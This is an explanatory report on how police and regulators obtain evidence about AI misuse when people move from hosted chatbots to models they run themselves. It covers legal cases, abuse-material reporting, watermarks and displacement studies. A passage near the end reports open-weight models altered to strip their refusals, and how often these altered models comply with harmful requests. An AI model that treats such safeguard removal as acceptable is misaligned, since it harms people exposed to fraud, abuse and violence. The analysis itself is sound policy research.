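Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the US government has considered the same duty for cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and made their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

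The department seems never to have adopted the proposal as a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. That revocation did not affect the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

The proposal would have covered services on which customers can run software of their choice. A person renting a server, who can install any open-weight model on it, would therefore have been identified. The rule probably wouldn't have covered many of the third-party hosts that sell access to the same models, because their customers can only send prompts to a fixed list of models and can't install anything. It also wouldn't have applied to someone who bought a gaming computer in a shop.

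| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Third-party host | Rented server, private use | Personal computer, private use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's service agreement and real-name rules | In force | Yes, if it serves the public in mainland China | No duty on the renter | No |
| UK age checks for pornography | In force | Yes, if its own tools publish pornographic images | No | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Yes, if it operates a companion chatbot | No | No |
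| California's age signal from operating systems | Due in January 2027 | Yes, if it offers an app | Probably not | Partly, through the operating system and apps |
| US identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, never adopted | Probably not, if customers only send prompts | Yes, for foreign customers | No |

### What an account can't prove

Even a hosting company often doesn't know who is using the model. The June directive barred a French student in Boston and allowed an American in Paris, but the student may pay with an American bank card and the American with a French one, so a company that relied on payment records could get both wrong. Users can also disguise their location, as Just Security notes.

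Business accounts are harder still, because one customer may represent thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that their software might automatically send requests to the models on behalf of foreign employees or contractors. Anthropic would see a request from a familiar American company, and only that company could find out who it was for.

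People also use accounts that belong to somebody else. A parent can pass an age check and hand the tablet to a child. Even a perfect identity check on Microsoft's customers wouldn't have identified the Storm-2139 group, which allegedly used stolen keys. Other people buy access from resellers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, partly through services that resell access. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so these accounts had already bypassed a rule about who could use it.

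Stricter checks would stop some of this, since 24,000 convincing identity documents are harder to obtain than 24,000 email addresses. They would also reduce honest users' privacy, because a company that verifies identity can link a named person to questions about an illness, a divorce or a crime. The documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to dispute a decision about their age.

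Companies can try to learn less about their users by estimating age instead of asking for documents. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can restore full access by submitting a selfie to an outside verification company. Estimating age spares most adults from showing identification, but it requires the company to analyse every user's behaviour.

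Privacy is already one of the main reasons people run models at home, and stricter identity checks on hosted services would give them another reason. A lawyer can download a model to avoid having a host store her client's secrets alongside a scan of her own passport. A fraudster can also download one after a host closes his account.

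## What evidence is left when no company keeps the logs?

Investigators can still use the suspect's devices and the traces that a crime leaves elsewhere, such as emails, bank transfers and messages on social networks. This evidence may be enough once they have a suspect. Finding one is harder without a hosting company's records, which can lead police to someone they had never heard of. Police need a reason to suspect a person before they can search that person's computer.

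### How police get records from a host

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act controls when companies may give customers' messages and records to the government. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act, passed in 1986, covers chatbots. Courts have long treated data passing between a person and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer answers, and they have treated search queries as the contents of one. Prompts to a chatbot and its replies look very similar to these communications.

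Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when he applied for a warrant for ChatGPT records, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok. Pfefferkorn admits that this is thin evidence, since the agent may have copied standard wording and the xAI warrant is sealed. If the Act does apply, the usual requirements are these:

| What police want | What they usually need |
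|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details and login addresses | A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval |
| Other account records, such as detailed activity logs | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation |
| Prompts and answers | A search warrant, based on probable cause |
| A copy kept safe while they prepare one of these | A preservation request, which obliges the company to keep the data for 90 days and can be renewed |
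| Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | No legal process, if the company agrees to disclose it |

As written, the Act lets police get some older messages without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that this was unconstitutional for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content since then. OpenAI does so, but Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. For account details, OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena or its equivalent, except in an emergency.

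Police can save a deleted ChatGPT conversation by sending OpenAI a preservation request within 30 days of its deletion. They have no comparable tool for a home computer, because asking a suspect to keep the files would mostly alert the suspect to delete them.

The same process should work for a third-party host if it kept any records. A cloud company that receives a warrant can also copy a rented server's disk.

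The number of requests for user data is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026: 620 for account information, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer in the second half of 2025. It provided data for both content requests but for only seven of the 20 requests for other information. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts.

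### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies must report some crimes without waiting for a request. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its systems must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the tipline and passes the reports to police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The law doesn't require companies to search for any of this, though many do.

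A person who runs a model at home isn't providing a service to anyone, so the reporting duty doesn't apply to them. The developer that published the weights has nothing to report, because it doesn't see what the model produces.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or file, so this total isn't a count of offenders.

The national figures need even more care. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, 1.5 million of which had some connection with generative AI. But Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of those after scanning its training data, and none contained offender or victim information that police could act on. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of the year all came from automated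 matching against known abuse images. None concerned AI-generated material, and many were false matches because Amazon had set its filter to catch too much rather than too little. Amazon says in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make these reports actionable.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the remaining reports. The largest group, more than 145,000 reports, concerned users who had used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file without a text prompt. More than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with a prompt, and about 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed such material. In over 133,000 reports, the company didn't give enough detail to show how AI was involved.

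Nobody seems to publish what share of AI-related reports leads to an investigation or arrest. About three-quarters of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and police couldn't use them. Roughly one in eight described a user possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Some of the vague reports may also have identified a user, so the share that was useful is still unknown.

Having a host doesn't guarantee good evidence. NCMEC lists 12 companies, including xAI and Character Technologies, that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, left out the information needed to locate the offence. It adds that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

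### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In October 2025, Forbes revealed what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data (Brewster 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). Homeland Security agents had spent a year trying to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some prompts and answers.

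The agents then asked OpenAI to find the account that had produced those exact exchanges and hand over the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public, and police arrested a suspect. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine. The prompts were reportedly harmless, and the agents may have learned enough from the undercover chats to identify him without OpenAI's help. The case shows that OpenAI can find an account from the text of its conversations, but not that police needed this to identify the suspect.

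This kind of search could help investigate the invoice fraud. The victim has the email, and if the fraudster drafted it with ChatGPT and sent it unchanged, OpenAI might be able to find the account that received its text. If the fraudster used a self-run model, there is no central collection of conversations to search.

Pfefferkorn considers the Maine warrant reasonable because it sought one user, against whom the agents had good evidence. She worries about "reverse prompt warrants" to identify everyone who typed a particular question. Police have used similar "geofence" warrants to demand that Google identify the phones near a crime scene, and these grew to over a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

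In *Chatrie v. United States*, a geofence warrant case decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures, when they obtain a person's phone location data from a company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case involved only a few hours of data. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough. The decision makes it harder to argue that people give up their constitutional protection whenever a company stores their data, but it concerned location data, and its effect on chatbot prompts remains open.

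### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says automated systems had flagged conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had reviewed the shooter's account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required. O'Leary also wrote that after the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

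O'Leary said OpenAI had since loosened its test, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, method and time in a conversation. O'Leary also said the company would have reported the account under the new criteria, but by then the user was known to have killed eight people. It would be more useful to know how many other users meet the new test, and how many of them are novelists, gamers or people in distress who would never hurt anyone.

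Canadian ministers threatened to regulate if OpenAI didn't change. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, argued in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that a reporting law was possible but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather make companies disclose their standards than make them report more users. The case for a legal duty is still fairly strong, since without one each company decides for itself when a threat to strangers is serious enough to report. But a duty with heavy penalties would encourage companies to report doubtful cases, and police would have to sort through them.

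The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. According to the government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis. The legal network GALA says a new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Critics, including a commentator in the Epoch Times, fear that companies would monitor users more closely in response.

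British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In October, OpenAI was challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

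None of these proposals would have much effect on a self-run model. The bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and is available through a public website or app. If the shooter had typed the same things into a model running on a laptop, no system would have flagged them and no employee would have had to decide whether to call the police.

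After an attack, however, the difference is smaller. Police in Tumbler Ridge also examined electronic devices, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, and those devices could have held a chat history if the shooter had used a local model.

### The investigation in *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg's case shows how police can catch someone who runs a model at home. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged him in May 2024, alleging he used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of young children, many of them sexual.

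According to prosecutors, Anderegg sent some of the pictures to a 15-year-old boy through Instagram and described how he had made them. Instagram, rather than an AI company, reported his account to NCMEC, which alerted the police. The police got a search warrant and seized his laptop, where they found the images and evidence of the prompts. He had allegedly written detailed sexual descriptions and used "negative prompts", which tell a model what to leave out, to stop it from drawing adults.

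The prompts made the evidence much stronger than the pictures alone, because they suggested that Anderegg had made the images himself rather than downloading them, and that he had intended them to show children. The laptop held the information that a hosting company's log would have supplied. A judge later dismissed the charge of private possession on constitutional grounds.

The police got their lead because Anderegg shared the pictures on Instagram, which could detect and report them. If he had kept them to himself, Instagram would have had nothing to report. If he had sent them through an end-to-end encrypted service, whose operator can't read messages, they might also have stayed hidden unless the boy or another recipient complained.

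Social networks probably catch other locally made images in the same way, often without knowing that a model made them. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that sent them had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC doesn't say how many came from self-run models.

### What a computer keeps

A conversation with a self-run model normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any record of the conversation comes from the surrounding software and the operating system.

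| Possible evidence | What it can show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and add-on files | Which models the person had, and whether any were specialised | The person deleted them or kept them on another disk |
| Saved chats and prompt histories | Requests, answers and refusals | The program never saved them, or the user turned saving off |
| Generated images | The output, often with the prompt and settings stored in the file | Editing, screenshots and some programs remove the stored settings |
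| Browser and download records | When and where the person got the model | The person cleared them or copied the model from a USB stick |
| Working memory | A conversation in progress | It disappears when the computer is switched off |

Many image programs record the prompt, the model and the "seed" (a number that fixes the random starting point) in the image file. With the same weights, software and settings, an examiner can often produce nearly the same picture again, which is good evidence of how someone made the original. This is harder with text, since chat programs usually pick words partly at random and may not save the seed.

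Encryption is the most serious obstacle. If the police seize a locked laptop and can't break in, they may have the whole record but be unable to read any of it. American courts disagree about when a judge can order a suspect to reveal a passcode. Deleted files are also harder to recover than they used to be, because modern solid-state drives tend to wipe the space those files occupied soon after deletion.

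Even if police can read the files on a computer, its owner could have edited the chat history or changed the clock, whereas a host's log comes from a company that usually has no stake in the case. If several people share the computer, police also have to prove who was typing. An account with a host doesn't prove that either, but the host can at least provide login times and network addresses to compare with a suspect's movements.

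A seized computer can also contain much more evidence than a host would have. The invoice fraudster's laptop might have the drafts, a list of targets, the fake invoice and the password for the bank account that received the money. OpenAI would have only the drafts and the fraudster's user account details.

### Grounds for searching a home

American police generally need a warrant to search a home computer, based on probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. They need much the same to get someone's prompts from OpenAI. The formal standard for getting the content of conversations doesn't change when someone switches to a self-run model, but police lose some of the ways they normally meet it.

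A hosting company can monitor its own service without a warrant because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies acting on their own initiative. If the company finds a crime and reports it, the report may give police probable cause to search the user's home. Police can also build a case in stages, using a subpoena to identify an account before they ask a judge for its contents. But nobody routinely examines what people do with models on their own machines, and police can't subpoena one small part of a suspect's laptop without alerting the suspect.

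Downloading a model isn't usually suspicious enough to make up for the missing logs. Some developers collect contact details before a download, but Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, note that this can record who obtained a model but not what they did with it. A list of people who downloaded Stable Diffusion would be mostly artists and hobbyists. A download of an add-on trained specifically to produce abuse images would be much better evidence, if the website kept a record of it.

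How much the missing logs matter depends on the crime. The company that paid the false invoice will go to the police, who can trace the money and the email account to a suspect without proving that the fraudster used AI. But someone who makes abuse images and never shares them, or who uses a model to plan an attack and tells nobody, may leave no complaint, payment or message to trace. In these cases, a host's monitoring may be the only source of suspicion before somebody gets hurt.

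### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

A self-run model can also affect what happens after police find a conversation. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) considered whether a defendant could keep his chats with Claude from prosecutors, and thought he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was under investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI found 31 of these documents when it searched his home. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim for several reasons, which don't all apply equally well to a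 self-run model:

- **Claude isn't a lawyer.** Rakoff thought this alone was enough to defeat the claim. It is just as true of a model on a laptop.
- **The chats weren't confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. A self-run user shares nothing with a host and accepts no such policy.
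- **Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from a lawyer.** His lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, and Claude says it can't give formal legal advice. Running the model at home wouldn't change who had suggested using it.

Someone who runs their own model would therefore have a better case than Heppner but could easily lose. Their most promising argument would be that the documents were private notes for a lawyer. Rakoff said Heppner's reports were unlike such notes because he had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Anthropic's service. Someone who drafted the same reports with a model on an offline laptop wouldn't have that problem, but they would still have to show that they wrote them to consult their lawyer.

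The advantage of a self-run model is clearer for information that was already privileged. Rakoff held that if Heppner had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with a third party. A user who types such advice into a self-run model doesn't share it with anyone.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected that claim because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. That reasoning doesn't depend on who runs the model. But other courts may protect what a person prepares without a lawyer's direction, and Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision that had done so. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a contrasting case in which the court protected AI-assisted work.

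Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the decision to mean that any use of AI gives up privilege. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the findings about Anthropic's policy may have little relevance to services with different terms. A privilege claim might therefore do better if it involves a business service that promises confidentiality and doesn't train on customers' data. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the decision's reasoning still applies to some of these services when non-lawyers use them for legal questions.

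The FBI found the documents in Heppner's house rather than getting them from Anthropic. It might have found them the same way if he had used a self-run model.

### Who benefits when there are no logs

The lack of a host's log protects other honest people besides lawyers. A patient can ask about a diagnosis without creating a record at a technology firm, and a journalist can summarise leaked documents without leaving a copy there that the government could demand.

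The warrant requirement gives users of hosted models some of this protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that prompts deserve the same protection as letters and emails because they reveal people's private thoughts. But a warrant protects people only as well as the laws and courts behind it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a demand for prompts about protests, or about abortion in a state that has banned it. A dissident in an authoritarian country has even less reason to trust the legal process. These people are safest when no company records their prompts.

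Running a model at home protects a dissident's conversations from demands to a host but not from a search of the home. If police seize the laptop unlocked, they may find every conversation in a folder. The dissident needs encryption and software that doesn't save chats, but a criminal can use the same tools to hide evidence. A law could require local software to keep a log, but people with something to hide would use a version without one, and everyone else would have a new file that a thief or an abusive partner could find.

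### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark that shows which model produced an image can replace a small part of the missing record. Mai and colleagues give the example of a seized device that contains both a marked image and the model that made the mark. Finding both can help police distinguish someone who created an abuse image from someone who downloaded it. Police still need other evidence, because a person who has the model could have downloaded an image that somebody else made with it.

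A mark embedded in an AI-generated image usually identifies the model rather than the person who used it. If a hosted service gives each image a unique identifier, the company may be able to match it to an account in its logs. California's mandatory latent disclosures include such an identifier, but when a self-run model adds one, there may be no record of whose computer produced the image. If a million people have downloaded the model, the mark does little to identify who made the image.

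The mark also has to survive changes to the model and to the file. Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether retraining a model removes a mark built into its weights. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring a signal's durability, the probability that someone can still read it after the changes an image is likely to go through. They conclude that watermarks and signed records often fail when people handle a file in ways the designers didn't plan for.

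Police can also use software that looks for signs of AI generation in an unmarked picture. Jia and colleagues compare such detectors on recaptured images, such as photographs of a screen. One detector was 89.6% accurate overall but 64.3% accurate on recaptured images, and another's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 1.4%. A detector's result may justify a closer look at a file, but it is weak evidence in a criminal trial and can't identify who made the picture.

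A watermark can't replace the missing record of a suspect's requests, since it can't reveal the prompt, the failed attempts or what the person planned to do with the result. It is even less useful for the invoice fraud, because a short email has little room for a hidden statistical pattern and the fraudster can remove much of it by rewriting a few sentences.

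## Is misuse moving to self-run models?

Some misuse is probably moving to self-run models, but nobody has measured how much. People certainly misuse these models, especially to make sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented. Whether the models account for a growing share of all AI misuse is much less certain. The evidence that hosting companies' enforcement drives people to them is weaker still, because the before-and-after studies mostly follow people from one website to another, not from a hosted model to their own computer.

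A few confirmed cases are enough to show that people misuse self-run models. To show that self-run models account for a growing share of misuse, researchers would have to count misuse of hosted and self-run models the same way at two different times. To show that enforcement by hosts causes the growth, they would also need to know what would have happened without it, ideally by comparing people a host banned with similar people it didn't. A rise in downloads of altered models after a crackdown could also result from better models, easier software or cheaper hardware.

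### What nobody can count

A hosting company can count the accounts it closes and the reports it sends to the authorities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports about criminals and spies they have caught using their models. These are good sources on hosted misuse, but a company's figures go up when it searches harder as well as when misuse increases. Nobody can produce the same figures for self-run models, so if OpenAI closed twice as many accounts next year, that wouldn't show whether the self-run share of misuse had risen or fallen.

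Researchers therefore depend on indirect signs. Mai and colleagues list several, including where a model is available, how people modify it and what its shared output looks like. They warn that uploaders supply much of this information and can easily falsify it. It also disappears when models move to private forums or file-sharing sites.

Download counts are hard to interpret. Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that Hugging Face publishes the number of downloads but not the number of people behind them. Someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud server may download it again each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Neither the number of downloads nor the number of people shows what anyone did with the model.

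A model's name or description doesn't prove its purpose either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that more than 29,000 models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models, matched search terms associated with abuse imagery. But the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which many harmless models would match.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Displacement occurs when enforcement in one place moves misconduct somewhere else. Even when this happens, enforcement may prevent much more misconduct than it moves.

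In an invented example, hosting companies stop 600 people from misusing their models. A quarter of them, or 150 people, switch to self-run models, and 80% of those do what they wanted. That makes 120 displaced cases, so the total number of misusers falls by 480.

Now suppose that 1,000 people were misusing hosted models before the crackdown and 200 were misusing self-run ones. These numbers are also invented.

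| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing hosted models | 1,000 | 400 |
| People misusing self-run models | 200 | 320 |
| Total | 1,200 | 720 |
| Self-run share | 17% | 44% |

Total misuse falls by 40%, but the self-run share more than doubles, so someone who looked only at the share might conclude that the crackdown had failed.

The crackdown could still do more harm than good if the people who switch become much more dangerous. In this example, each of the 120 would have to cause five times as much harm as the average person among the 600 to cancel out the benefit. That seems unlikely for the invoice fraudster, who would write much the same emails with either kind of model. It is more plausible for abuse imagery, because someone with an altered model can make any number of images without being refused or reported. People who switch might also share what they learn with newcomers,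 and police would lose the host's records of all 120.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ between crimes. A committed offender is more likely to spend a weekend setting up software than a teenager acting on impulse is. Hosts also ban some innocent people, who may then run models at home and add to the download figures without misusing the models.

### Sexual images of children and adults

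The clearest evidence that some offenders prefer self-run models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". The charity's analysts saw offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them. The offenders feared that a company would keep their data and that someone could trace them.

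This suggests that monitoring by hosts influences where people commit this crime. It doesn't show displacement, because these offenders may never have used a hosted model. They are also unusually cautious, and a person careless enough to ask Grok for abuse images may never join a dark-web forum.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded more AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025 than in 2024, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery rose from 193 to 491. The IWF found 8,029 such images and videos in 2025, which is only about 15% more than in 2024, based on its two-year total of 15,036. Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443.

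The IWF says the video total partly depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It thinks several open-source video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise. Its analysts also believe that offenders moved from still images to video, though the IWF doesn't record this. The published totals also don't separate self-run models from hosted ones. The analysts never see a lot of the material, because offenders keep it on offline devices or share it through encrypted networks.

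For images of adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted downloadable models that imitate real people. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that teach a general image model what one person looks like. Some of these people were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

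The researchers then examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that people had built from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged just over 2,000 to be deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women.

Not all of these models were for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and fewer than 1% as "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had reason to omit these tags. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, and couldn't count those other people had made.

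Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Civitai didn't ban models of real people until May 2025, so the release of a better open-weight model is a more likely explanation for this increase than the ban.

### What happened after bans

Civitai's ban on content depicting real people provides some evidence of what happens when a large website changes its rules. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and to new laws. Civitai had already tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025.

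Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, observed a sudden move to another site, CivArchive, on 24 April. CivArchive keeps descriptions of models and links to copies elsewhere, and it publishes no content policy. The researchers identified 23,947 image models across eight sites whose creators advertised them for uses that model hubs forbid or restrict. About 12% were still available through CivArchive after the original site had banned them. The study defines harm broadly, since 38% of the models involved intellectual property infringement, and it counts each version and copy separately.

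Users also organised to preserve models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models, a figure from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic at the University of Zurich. The reporter found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, where uploaders had given them names such as "Test model". People could find them through a separate website that matched their original names to the new links.

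The reporter therefore found roughly a tenth of the deleted models, and other copies probably exist elsewhere. But someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found the models the reporter did, so the ban may have deterred casual users even though it didn't stop determined ones.

Evidence from the anonymous forum 4chan also suggests that deleted models are easy to recover. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines sexual image models that people shared there, nearly all of them through one archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that mentions of models and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, "suggesting possible displacement" from Civitai. The rise is weak evidence of displacement, because it came two months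 after the ban and could have had another cause.

Civitai's ban restricted the supply of downloadable models, so many of the people it affected were probably already running models themselves. Their move to another download site is weak evidence of what ChatGPT or Grok users do after losing an account.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) more carefully compares activity before and after a crackdown. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing an essential service provider. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

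They estimated how much deepfake activity each forum would have had without these two events. For each forum, they combined activity in sections for other kinds of pornography into a "synthetic control" that had tracked the deepfake section before the events. Actual deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimated level on all three forums, and the increases lasted.

Activity on one forum began to rise before either event, so better software or some other cause may have contributed to the increase. The two events were also too close together for the researchers to separate their effects. The researchers found no sign that the forums were taking deepfakes down, so the study can't show what strict enforcement would have done.

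The study also measures posts and requests regardless of which model made the images. Some images may have come from self-run models and others from a website that charges for each picture. In the invented example, researchers using this method could detect some of the 120 displaced cases but not the full effect on the original 600. A net figure would also have to include the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed.

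Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether misuse is moving to self-run models. Such a test would follow people after a hosting company banned them or tightened its safeguards, and count how many switched to a self-run model.

### Altered text models

Many people publish versions of open-weight text models altered to stop refusing requests. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model) by September 2025. People had downloaded them about 43 million times. By comparison, one ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38 million downloads, and Hugging Face hosted more than two million models. His search terms also included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily indicate a harmful purpose.

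Sokhansanj then tested 20 altered models with harmful requests, such as for election disinformation and help with crimes. In the published version of the study, the altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some mid-sized models complied as often as much larger ones, so a person doesn't need the most powerful hardware to run a model that rarely refuses.

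Later counts show rapid growth in altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the alteration became popular, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counts more than 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024.

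These totals differ because they measure different things. Sokhansanj's figure includes many compressed copies, 10a Labs lists copies separately, and NPR's covers a single method. All three point to a large increase in supply, and the new tool probably contributed more to the jump in late 2025 than anything hosting companies did.

10a Labs also looked for software that uses altered models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. It used an AI model to classify them, and nobody checked the model's accuracy against human judgments. It classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for hacking and fraud. The rest could have had either honest or harmful uses. The projects had an average of about seven "stars" (GitHub's version of a like), so most probably had few users.

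Evidence of what people do with altered models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended a tool for altering open-weight models. Misuse might start to move to self-run models this way, when a model refuses a request and someone suggests an alternative. But Michigan Public doesn't say whether the user took the advice.

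The evidence about hacking is no better. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools among the GitHub projects, but security professionals use such tools to test their own systems. It labelled only nine projects as dedicated malware generators. Hosting companies' threat reports can show that some hackers still use hosted models, but not how many others have left.

### Why many offenders stay with hosted services

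Running a model at home takes some effort, and many offenders don't bother. Michigan Public notes that people have used ordinary chatbots to plan mass violence and make abuse imagery despite the safeguards. The administrator of the child exploitation site in the Maine case used ChatGPT, although he had good reason to avoid leaving records with a company. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed.

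Some offenders go to considerable trouble to use a hosted model. In 2024, the Storm-2139 group allegedly stole Microsoft customers' keys to make forbidden images, even though anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free. They may have wanted better images, or a service they could sell to people who didn't know how to run a model.

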